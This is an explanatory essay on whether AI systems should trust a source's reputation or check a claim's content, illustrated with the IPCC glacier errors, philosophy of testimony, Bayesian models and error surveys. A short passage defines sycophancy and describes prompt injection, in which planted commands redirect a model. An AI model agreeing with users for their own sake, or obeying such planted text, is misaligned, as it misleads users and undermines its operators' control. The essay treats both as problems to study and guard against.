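# Source reputation versus content checking in how AI systems form beliefs

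## Two ways to decide whether to believe a claim

A reader can decide whether to believe a claim by considering its source's reputation, meaning what people generally think of whoever made the claim, or by checking the content of the claim itself. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people combine the two methods. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from enormous amounts of other people's text, look up documents while they answer, and pass on what they find to users who may never open the originals.

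Source reputation and content checking can lead to opposite conclusions about a claim, as a small error in a famous report shows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body affiliated with the United Nations, assesses research on global warming. Chris Field, who took over part of its work in 2008, spoke of its reputation as "a real gold standard in assessment" in the Associated Press's *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010). In its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2007) printed a table of Himalayan glacier measurements. It listed the Pindari Glacier as having retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, an average of 135.2 metres a year. Whoever calculated that average had divided by 21 instead of 121, the number of years in the period. Dividing by 121 gives 23.5 metres a year, the corrected figure in the IPCC's *Errata* (2013).

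Suppose a user gives an assistant the chapter as first printed and asks how fast the Pindari Glacier was retreating. The assistant can repeat the printed figure of 135.2, which is nearly six times too high, and cite one of the most respected references in the world for it. Or it can do the division using the other numbers in the same row, which takes no knowledge of glaciers, and tell the user that the reference is wrong.

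### Reputation and reliability

*Source reputation* is what people generally think of a source before they examine the claim at hand. It can be based on a name, an office, a venue such as a journal, or popularity. *Source reliability* is how often the source's claims of a given kind are true. Reputation is an imperfect guide to reliability, and *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, explains why the two come to differ. In a small group, people who deal with someone directly can compare their experiences and correct that person's reputation. In larger groups, most people who pass on a reputation cannot assess it and accept it because others do.

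Reliability also varies within a single source. According to Sperber and colleagues, an informant has to be competent and willing to share what she knows, and both can change with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Tracking all this is laborious, so people often settle for a general impression. In the glacier case, a general impression of the IPCC would miss the difference between its working groups. The first, which covers the physical science, documented glacier melt in detail and got it right. The errors were in half a page of a regional chapter by the second. Graham Cogley, the geographer who made them public, told the Associated Press that he still considered the great bulk of the panel's work trustworthy. Roger Pielke Jr., a professor of science policy, saw a "systematic breakdown" of procedure and thought there could be more mistakes. Counting the errors in the panel's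 other pages could settle that disagreement in a way that its reputation could not.

*Content checking* means testing the claim itself, and *source deference* means accepting a claim because of its attributed source. Deference is often sensible. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes how readers fall back on the source when they lack the competence to judge the content, and someone who cannot read a glacier survey has little else to go on. Deference becomes *authority bias* when the source's standing gets more weight than its reliability on the matter warrants. If anyone can check a panel's claim by repeating a division, the panel's standing warrants almost no weight.

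The figure of 135.2 is a *trusted-but-wrong input*, a false statement from a source that the system generally has good reason to trust. The other eight rows of the table pass the same division check. An assistant that rejects the Pindari average but keeps the other rows shows *selective discernment*, which means trusting faulty evidence less while still trusting sound evidence. An assistant that overreacts by discarding the whole table, or by no longer trusting the IPCC on anything, shows blanket scepticism and loses eight correct figures because of a single error.

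### Four kinds of content check

Content checking covers four different tests, and the half page on Himalayan glaciers fails every one of them.

Recalculation shows that 135.2 is wrong. It takes little effort and is close to conclusive, but it works only where a source prints the numbers behind its result, and it doesn't test those numbers. If the surveyors misjudged where the ice ended in 1845, 23.5 is wrong as well.

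A check of internal consistency compares a document's statements with one another. The IPCC chapter gives the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, but the next paragraph gives it as 500,000 square kilometres. That paragraph also says that the glaciers will very likely disappear by 2035, and then that they will shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, who reconstructed the affair for Yale Climate Connections (2010), found that a reviewer had pointed out the second contradiction before publication ("100,000? You just said it will disappear"). The writing team acknowledged the comment but didn't change the sentence. A contradiction proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which statement to reject, so another check is usually needed.

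Fit with prior knowledge can often break the tie. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) compared the claim with what glaciologists already knew. The true area was about 33,000 square kilometres, and for the ice to vanish by 2035, the rate of loss after 1999 would have to be 25 times the rate estimated for 1960 to 1999. But the prior knowledge may itself be mistaken. Sperber and colleagues point out that when a trusted source contradicts a firmly held belief, the listener has to lower her confidence in one or the other, and it is not immediately clear which. If she always keeps her existing belief, she will never learn anything surprising.

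The last test is independent corroboration, meaning whether others reached the same conclusion on their own. The year 2035 had apparent support from two 1999 magazines, the Indian *Down to Earth* and the British *New Scientist*, from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, and then from the IPCC chapter. All of these trace back to one glaciologist, Syed Iqbal Hasnain, whose own unpublished study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. *Down to Earth* even made him look like two separate sources by quoting him alongside a commission's report of which he was the only credited author. Sperber and colleagues argue that an idea's popularity supports it only if people came to hold it independently. They add that ideas tend to change as they spread, so even a sound original may not support the current version. The prediction about shrinking area seems to have changed in this way. It appears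 to come from a 1996 paper on all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350.

Copied mistakes can reveal that one source relied on another, even when the citations don't show it. The IPCC cited WWF, and Cogley and colleagues traced the 2035 sentence through the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins argue that it came from *Down to Earth* instead, because the magazine's table contains the same division by 21 as the IPCC's, while WWF's has the correct rate of about 23 metres a year. Their reconstruction fits the details better, though they call part of it speculation. A second document may also add little evidence. WWF's figure comes from the same 1845–1966 study, so it corroborates the correct division but provides no new evidence about the ice. Readers also need to know something about the sources to work out who copied from whom, so they can't do this check without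 considering names at all.

### What it means for a model to believe a claim

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs as people do. To study what sways them, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it gives the claim as its answer, is confident in it, and acts on it. The assistant with the IPCC chapter might answer 135.2. Researchers can then ask how sure it is, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which has a model place its earlier answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 or more). To test whether the model acts on the claim, the user might ask how far the ice will retreat in the next ten years at the same rate. A model that acts on the printed average will forecast 1,352 metres, and one that does not will forecast 235.

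These signs may not agree, but researchers can test whether they do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose inferring a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, treating it as a degree of belief, and checking whether it predicts how the model responds to new prompts. When these predictions fail, describing what the model believes does little to explain its behavior.

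*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) argues that two states hold the same belief only if every way of reading them out gives the same result, both now and after the same new evidence. Suppose two assistants both answer 23.5, one by doing the division and the other by copying the figure from the corrected table. If the IPCC announced that the correction had been a mistake, only the second would have reason to change its answer. An experimenter cannot tell from a correct answer alone, even a confident one, which method an assistant used. To find out, the experimenter has to change either the source or the content while keeping the other fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

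### How claims reach a model, and where reputation acts

Claims reach a language model by two routes. The first is training, in which a developer adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting text. What the weights then store is called *parametric knowledge*, and much of it is no longer linked to its source. For example, by 2010 people had repeated the 2035 date many times in good faith, and many others have since written about it as a blunder. A model trained on both kinds of text may be able to state the date, the correction or both, but it has no record of which page each came from. A human claim can in principle be traced through a chain of sources to the person who first made it and their authority for making it, but *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* says that a language model "severs that chain".

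The other route is the input, which is all the text a model receives when it answers: the user's messages, the standing instructions of the company that runs the service (the system prompt), the output of tools such as calculators and databases, summaries of earlier conversations, and documents from a search. Claims in the input often come with a named source. The input can also expose a *knowledge conflict*, in which two documents disagree, as the first printing and the errata do, or a document disagrees with parametric knowledge. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which deals with conflicts between documents, describes a source's presumed credibility, based on general assumptions about sources of its type, and its reputed credibility, based on what others report about it.

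Many assistants get their documents through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search step fetches passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. A source's reputation can influence each stage.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator decides which pages to index. The operator may admit only certain publishers or exclude sites with a poor reputation, and the system can't use the excluded pages to correct errors in the indexed ones. A program splits the chosen pages into passages and stores them in searchable form.

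When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query, then scores and ranks the stored passages. The score mostly reflects how well a passage matches the query, but it can also include the source's standing. Web search engines have long counted the links that lead to a page and given more weight to links from pages that themselves attract many. Sperber and colleagues describe each link as an implicit judgement of the page's worth, which the engine compiles into a rank. The system keeps only the top few passages. Ranking by match can miss relevant passages. For example, the IPCC's erratum for the Pindari Glacier gives a page, a table, a line and the two numbers, but the errata sheet never names the glacier. A keyword search for "Pindari" would find the faulty chapter and miss its correction.

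Next the system pastes the chosen passages into the model's input and labels them, perhaps with a title, a web domain and a date. An operator could add a rating of each source, or remove the names so that the model has only the content. Labels can also get lost by accident. On the IPCC's archived web page, the Pindari row now shows the corrected figure, but the withdrawn paragraph about 2035 still appears in full, with only the word "Errata" above it. A program that splits the page at the wrong point will deliver the paragraph without that word.

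The model then weighs the passages against one another and against its parametric knowledge, and writes an answer. Most experiments examine this stage, where the model can defer to a name or check the content. But even a model that ignored every label would still be working from passages selected partly by reputation.

Finally, the model cites a source, which may be the passage it actually used or the most reputable of several that agree. Either way, the reader sees the source's name and again faces the choice between trusting its reputation and checking the claim.

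### Believing a source, agreeing with a user, obeying an instruction

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a claim because the user made it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) distinguishes this well-studied problem from the less studied one of judging the sources a model draws together. An assistant is being sycophantic if it says 135.2 because the user seems sure of it, whereas it is showing source deference if the user has no opinion and it says 135.2 because the IPCC printed it. The two are also distinct inside models, but they can easily occur together in ordinary conversation, for instance when a user pastes in the IPCC table and says it settles the matter. A test meant to isolate one therefore has to hold the other constant.

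Obeying a source's instructions is different from deferring to it about what is true. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls those whose instructions count "principals". These are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Search results, documents and tool outputs are instead "conversational inputs", and Claude should use judgement about how far to trust them. It should rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but treat unreliable websites with scepticism. If a shared email contains instructions, Claude should note that fact and not carry them out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. One purpose of such rankings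 is to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in online text. OpenAI attributes the danger to models treating untrusted instructions as authoritative.

A source's authority to instruct an AI assistant doesn't show how accurate its claims are. A developer may outrank a web page on what the assistant should do, yet the page may be a far better source on glaciers. An assistant can also follow an instruction without believing anything new. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, and the assistant can comply without changing its beliefs about the weather. Obedience and belief overlap when an instruction is about whom to believe. An operator may tell Claude to trust what users say about their occupation, and if Claude then accepts that a user is a nurse, it is both following the operator's instruction and taking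 the user's word.

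## When trusting a source is rational: arguments and a probability model

When an assistant takes a user's word that she is a nurse, it does what people do all day. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what makes this reasonable. A simple probability model can express their arguments and show how much more or less credible a claim and its source should each become when the source makes the claim.

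### Evidence or default trust

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that trust in testimony comes from experience. Nothing about a report ties it to the fact it describes, so the only reason to believe witnesses is that people have usually found their reports to match the facts. How far to believe a report then depends on how regularly reports of that kind have proved true. Hume thought a reader should be more suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in the matter, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully.

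Experience also bears on the reported event itself. If a credible witness reports something that hardly ever happens, our experience of witnesses favors belief, our experience of such events counts against it, and each weakens the other. Hume cited a Roman saying about stories too incredible to believe even from Cato, a statesman of great authority. His general maxim was that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Hume accepted that this rule can lead people to reject true reports. He wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although the reports were true.

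Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), took the opposite view. According to Sperber and colleagues' summary, he held that God gave people matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that people are entitled to rely on the second. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* adds that Reid thought this trust was unlimited in children, who learn to resist it as they grow up. Hume would have trouble explaining this, because if people inferred the reliability of testimony from experience, small children ought to trust least, since they have the least experience.

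Modern philosophers call Hume's side reductionist because it reduces the case for testimony to perception and inference. They call Reid's side, which Tony Coady defended in 1992, anti-reductionist. Coady argued that nobody has observed enough first-hand to establish that testimony is generally reliable, and that words could hardly have acquired shared meanings unless most of what people said with them was true. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, asks for less than Hume seems to. She thinks a hearer needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion, but doesn't first have to show that people generally tell the truth. Sperber and colleagues link her later work to a middle position, which holds that people's actual habits, including some vigilance, are probably reasonable and so a guide to how people ought to behave.

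In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thinks the reductionist case is less hopeless than Coady supposed. A small child can usually see what a speaker is looking at, such as a cat, and so can learn early that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know. But Goldman doesn't think anyone has to settle the dispute before deciding whom to believe. Suppose a man nearby is describing passing cars while your eyes are closed. You may have some reason to believe him, whether by default or from experience, but you lose it when you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. And if two experts contradict each other, default trust supports both equally, so it doesn't help you choose between them. The two sides therefore disagree much more about where trust should start than about what should change it.

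### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

Sperber and colleagues object to the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when something seems wrong, because people must already be paying attention to notice that something is wrong. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide only because they all pay some attention to each other.

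Some well-known experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show the opposite, that people accept everything they read at first and reject some of it afterwards. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. But it makes no difference to most people whether a Monishna is a star. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative even if false, and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

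People can direct this vigilance at the source, asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or at the content. Some claims can be judged on content alone. A logical proof is believable even from a liar, and "I am mute" is false whenever someone says it aloud. For most claims, though, the hearer has to compare the content with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues suggest that she mainly uses the few beliefs that came to mind while she was working out what the speaker meant. This check takes little effort, but it will miss contradictions with things she knows that didn't come to mind.

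When a claim conflicts with a hearer's beliefs, she can often decide by comparing her trust in the source with her confidence in those beliefs. She can dismiss a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner. If a man who looks to be in his early twenties tells her he is 29, she can correct her guess. The decision is harder when a trusted source contradicts a confident belief, and a rule for combining the two would help there. Many hearers also know too little about the subject to check the content at all.

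### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman asks how someone with no usable opinions about a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. But she may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because it supports a belief about the subject only by supporting a belief about the expert. Such evidence is easy to fake, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness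 can seem better informed than he is.

Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives a novice a reason to ask who paid for a study, but it doesn't show which group was nearer the truth, because companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, and it would also make the field's credentials and consensus less reliable as evidence.

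Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although a novice who can't answer questions in a field seems unable to mark an expert's past answers. His solution is that novices can later check some claims that they can't check now. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something about the field. Similarly, people won't need to be glaciologists to see in 2035 whether the Himalayan glaciers have disappeared. Such a track record measures a source's reliability directly, whereas credentials mostly reflect its reputation among other experts. But it covers only claims that eventually become easy to check, and a source may do better or worse on the rest.

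*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving the problem up. It accepts that novices have little chance of settling the issue themselves, because experts have far more training, and that Goldman had good reasons for asking novices to judge the experts instead. But it doubts that judging the experts will reliably give novices a better-justified opinion.

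### A model of source and claim

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a way to calculate what to believe when a fairly trusted source makes an improbable claim. They wrote about scientific instruments, but the same mathematics applies to witnesses and reference works. In its simplest form the model has three quantities:

- *h* is the probability of the claim before the source speaks.
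- *r* is the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and never if it is false.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim. Such a source pays no attention to the facts, so *a* is the same whether the claim is true or false.

The model also assumes that, before the source speaks, learning whether it is reliable would reveal nothing about whether the claim is true.

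The source can come to assert the claim in three ways. The claim may be true and the source reliable, which has probability *hr*. The claim may be true and the source unreliable but happen to assert it, with probability *h*(1 − *r*)*a*. Or the claim may be false and an unreliable source asserts it anyway, with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*. These add up to *hr* + *a*(1 − *r*), the total probability of the assertion. Dividing the cases in which the claim is true by this total gives the new probability of the claim, and dividing the case in which the source is reliable by it gives the new level of trust:

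P(claim true | source asserts it) = *h*[*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)] / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

P(source reliable | source asserts it) = *hr* / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose a reader has 90% trust in a source, thinks an unreliable source would assert the claim half the time, and gives the claim a 1% chance of being true. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 such cases.

| Claim | Source | Cases | Cases in which the source asserts the claim |
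|---|---|---:|---:|
| True | Reliable | 90 | 90 |
| True | Unreliable | 10 | 5 |
| False | Reliable | 8,910 | 0 |
| False | Unreliable | 990 | 495 |

The source asserts the claim in 590 cases. The claim is true in 95 of them, so its probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.16. The source is reliable in 90 of the 590, so the probability that it is reliable falls from 0.90 to about 0.15. The reader should consider the claim far more likely than before but still probably false, and she should lose most of her confidence in the source.

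This is close to what Hume called the "mutual destruction of belief and authority", although he described subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger. His maxim also has a counterpart in the model. The claim becomes more likely true than false only if a true assertion was more probable than a false one. If the claim has a 1% initial chance of being true, *r* must be above 0.98.

The model also shows when a surprising claim should lower trust in its source. A reliable source asserts the claim with probability *h* and an unreliable one with probability *a*, so trust falls if *h* is smaller than *a* and rises if it is larger. With *a* at 0.5, every claim that the reader thinks less likely than not will reduce her trust. That value suits a source that can only say yes or no. If the source names one figure out of a hundred equally likely ones, an unreliable source would name that figure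 only 1% of the time. With *a* at 0.01, the probability of the same improbable claim rises to about 0.90 and trust in the source stays at 0.90. Precise claims from good sources can therefore deserve belief even when each was improbable beforehand. But real mistakes aren't spread evenly over the possibilities. Someone who miscopies 2350 is much more likely to write 2035 than a random year, and a reader who knows this should use a larger *a* for 2035.

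The model doesn't specify where the first value of *r* comes from, which is the question that divides Hume and Reid. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out other limits. The model treats an unreliable source as a randomiser, so it cannot represent a liar, whose statements are informative because they are systematically false. It also assumes that a reliable source never errs, so if a source asserts a claim, denies it and asserts it again, trust in it drops to zero. This is too harsh for a large reference work, which is bound to contain some mistakes. It makes more sense there to read *r* as the chance that the source is reliable on the claim in question.

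Merdes and colleagues also tested what a reader gains by revising her trust as reports come in. They simulated agents that received ten reports about one claim from a single source, and varied the source's accuracy from always wrong to always right. Agents that revised their trust after each report ended up hardly more accurate than an agent that kept its trust fixed at 0.66. Agents that began by mildly trusting a consistent liar failed to discover that it was lying, because they judged the source by whether it agreed with their beliefs, which had come partly from the source itself. Goldman recommends comparing a source's past claims with known outcomes instead. Where outcomes are missing, some retrieval algorithms try to estimate reliability from patterns across many sources, but a reader with one source and no outcomes has little evidence of its reliability.

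### When a check raises a false alarm

Content checks make mistakes too. Suppose an assistant checks all 20,000 claims in a reference work, 3% of which are wrong. (This error rate is invented, but surveys have measured real ones.) The check flags 90% of the wrong claims and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 540 of the 600 wrong claims and 970 of the 19,400 correct ones. A flagged claim is wrong with probability 540/1,510, or about 0.36, so most of the claims the check flags are correct, even though the check looks accurate.

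The general formula, with *e* for the source's error rate, *d* for the share of errors that the check detects and *f* for its false-alarm rate, is:

P(claim wrong | flagged) = *ed* / [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Catching more errors barely raises the probability that a flagged claim is wrong. A check that caught every error but still flagged 5% of correct claims would raise it only to 0.38. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% raises it to about 0.85, because the check then flags only 97 correct claims.

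What the assistant does with a flagged claim matters as much. Suppose it replaces every flagged claim with its own answer, which is right exactly when the reference is wrong. With 5% false alarms, it removes 540 errors but introduces 970, so the total rises from 600 to 1,030, and trusting the reference blindly would have been better. With 0.5% false alarms, the total falls to 157. A check with many false alarms is therefore useful mainly for picking out claims that need a closer look. The claims it passes are also more reliable than before, with only about 0.3% of them wrong.

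The probability that a flagged claim is wrong also depends on the source. If the reference were wrong 30% of the time, a claim flagged by the original check would have about a 0.89 probability of being wrong. An assistant therefore needs to estimate the source's reliability to interpret the result of its own content check, unless false alarms are so rare that the estimate hardly matters, as with the division that showed the Pindari figure was wrong.

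### When an argument screens off its author

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in terms of probability that a speaker's authority matters much less once the listener can assess the argument itself. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each assert something surprising about rocks without giving reasons. A listener should believe the geologist far more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the listener should believe them nearly equally. If instead one speaker has a good argument and the other a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials does little to close the gap in how believable their claims are.

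Yudkowsky explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it is on, so someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Once she knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and knowing that it is night doesn't change it, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler *screens off* the night, or that slipperiness and night are conditionally independent given the sprinkler.

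Yudkowsky arranges truth, argument and authority in a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is then evidence of the truth only because it is evidence that good arguments exist. For someone who already knows how good the arguments are, it adds nothing:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

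The equation holds for the Pindari average, which a reader can recalculate, but not for the 2,840 metres it was calculated from, which came from a survey she can't inspect. So even within one row of a table, she sometimes should judge one number by its content but has to judge another largely by its source.

Many arguments contain some steps a reader can check and others she can't. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which must hold, and she can verify only five. Suppose also that a specialist gets such steps right 99% of the time and an amateur 90%, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. After she has verified her five, the other five all hold with probability 0.95 if the specialist wrote the argument and 0.59 if the amateur did. If she could verify all ten, the author would make no difference. The equation applies only if she knows how good the argument is, but she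 knows only how good it looks to her, so the author's competence remains evidence about the steps she can't check.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He assumes a listener who can follow the technical arguments, since to anyone else they are "just impressive noises". He also allows that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and the listener cannot correct for this by studying the evidence the speaker did use. In the chain, truth then affects the expert's belief by a second path, through evidence missing from the argument, and the equation no longer holds. He considers the remaining weight of authority slight and easy for a stronger argument to overcome. That is fair for a reader who is nearly as competent as the author, but for a novice that weight can be the difference between a probability of 0.95 and one of 0.59.

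### Why copies do not corroborate

More sources seem to make a claim more credible, but Goldman proves that they may add nothing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. When the guru, X, and a follower, Y, both assert a claim, the strength of their joint evidence is the probability of both assertions if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false. This ratio splits into two factors:

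[P(X asserts | true) / P(X asserts | false)] × [P(Y asserts | X asserts, true) / P(Y asserts | X asserts, false)]

A blind follower always repeats the guru, whether or not the claim is true, so the second factor is 1 and the follower adds no support. The factor is also 1 if Y repeats only 80% of what X says but is just as likely to repeat a falsehood as a truth, since 0.8/0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A second source adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

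The earlier example, with *h* at 0.01, *r* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.5, shows how much this matters. One assertion raised the claim's probability to 0.16. The table gives the probability after a second assertion.

| Where the second assertion comes from | Second factor | Probability of the claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| A source that copied the first | 1 | 0.16 |
| A source that copies 80% of the time and otherwise investigates for itself | 1.2 | 0.19 |
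| The same source, which guesses afresh if it is unreliable | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| An equally good source that investigated for itself | 19 | 0.78 |

A hundred copies would also leave the claim's probability at 0.16. The magazines and reports that repeated the 2035 glacier date belong in the first row, or close to it.

The third row assumes that unreliable sources give random answers, which is true of few written sources. Bovens and Hartmann show that two positive readings from one instrument always support a hypothesis better than a single positive reading, and can support it better than one from each of two independent instruments. In one of their examples, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, gives a positive reading 20% of the time. Two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80, whereas one from each of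 two instruments raises it to 0.77. The repeated result suggests that the instrument isn't giving readings at random. But a faulty instrument may make the same mistake every time, and a misprinted table will show the same error however often it is read. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as randomisers and for comparing only the extremes of dependence, when most real sources are somewhere between.

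The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people who know nothing about how experts influence one another may assume the experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field so often learn from the same teachers and authorities. He therefore thinks a novice should not side with the larger of two groups on numbers alone. A smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh it.

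A second source can be independent of the first even if it knows the first source's view. In Goldman's account, Y can start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Y's agreement then counts, because Y might have found a mistake. By the same reasoning, a second check on a flagged claim helps an assistant only to the extent that it could disagree with the first. In the earlier example, a flagged claim was wrong with probability 0.36. If a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes also flags the claim, that probability rises to 0.91, but if the second check always makes the same mistakes as the first, it stays at 0.36.

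## Surveys of errors in reputable references

The last section's example used an invented 3% error rate. Researchers have measured real error rates, ranging from about 3% to more than 40%, in Wikipedia, AI research papers, medical journals and the answer keys that developers use to grade language models. Readers can't use these figures to rank the sources, because the surveys defined errors differently and chose what to inspect in different ways.

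### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They split passages from a 1 November 2024 copy into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. A fact counted as inconsistent if anything else in Wikipedia contradicted it.

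Nobody can compare a fact with the whole encyclopedia by hand, so the team built CLAIRE, a program in which a language model searches Wikipedia, reads the results and uses them to choose its next search. It can also look up how two people with similar names differ, or request an explanation of an unfamiliar term. It then presents its evidence and a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a contradiction is, and a person makes the final decision. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. Finding this contradiction requires opening a second article, subtracting the dates and confirming that both articles are about the same man.

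The team ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random. It flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The other 21 flags were false alarms, about 3% of the facts with no confirmed contradiction but nearly half of all flags, much as in the invented example. CLAIRE often confused people who share a name and sometimes treated rounding as a contradiction.

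The share of false statements in Wikipedia could be higher or lower than the 3.3% contradiction rate. When two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be the correct one, so the 3.3% includes some true facts. A mistake that appears only once in Wikipedia, or that appears the same way everywhere, contradicts nothing and goes uncounted. Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, but it is a lower bound only on the contradiction rate.

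The same team made a test set for contradiction detectors, WikiCollide, in which 34.7% of the 955 facts are inconsistent. This is not an estimate of the rate across Wikipedia, because a filter had already removed most of the facts that looked sound. More than half of the contradictions involve numbers, and 23% are between numbers that differ by one, often years. Another 10.6% come from different definitions of a term, so both statements may be correct. CLAIRE did better on this set than two simpler detectors, but given one consistent and one inconsistent fact, it would give the inconsistent one the higher score only about 75% of the time.

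The paper also gives figures by subject, including 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. These can't be rates of confirmed contradiction, since every figure it quotes is above the overall rate of 3.3%.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that remain in research papers after peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before publication. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 read 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It checked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that disagrees with a table. In a second pass, GPT-5 removed false alarms and marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.

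The checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. The number also rose when the team gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices alone do not explain the increase. Across all three venues, the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers.

These counts depend on how accurate the checker is. The researchers examined 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the false alarms came from the software that converts a page into text, which in one case dropped a square root sign and led the checker to report the formula as wrong. To estimate how much the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the planted mistakes. If both rates held for the whole sample, the overall average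 of 4.66 flags per paper would correspond to about 6.5 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Most of the mistakes are minor. Human reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive. That share is probably too high for papers in general, because the researchers chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged something as substantive. In the full sample, the share of papers in which the checker flagged at least one mistake as substantive was lowest at ICLR (23.8%), higher at NeurIPS (30.8%) and highest in TMLR (36.0%).

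A few of the mistakes were serious. A single invalid step in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control undermined three of its four main theoretical results. An ICLR 2018 paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so the true size must have come from its training. A third paper listed 500 optimisation steps in the text but 1,000 in a table, an inconsistency a reader could notice without outside knowledge.

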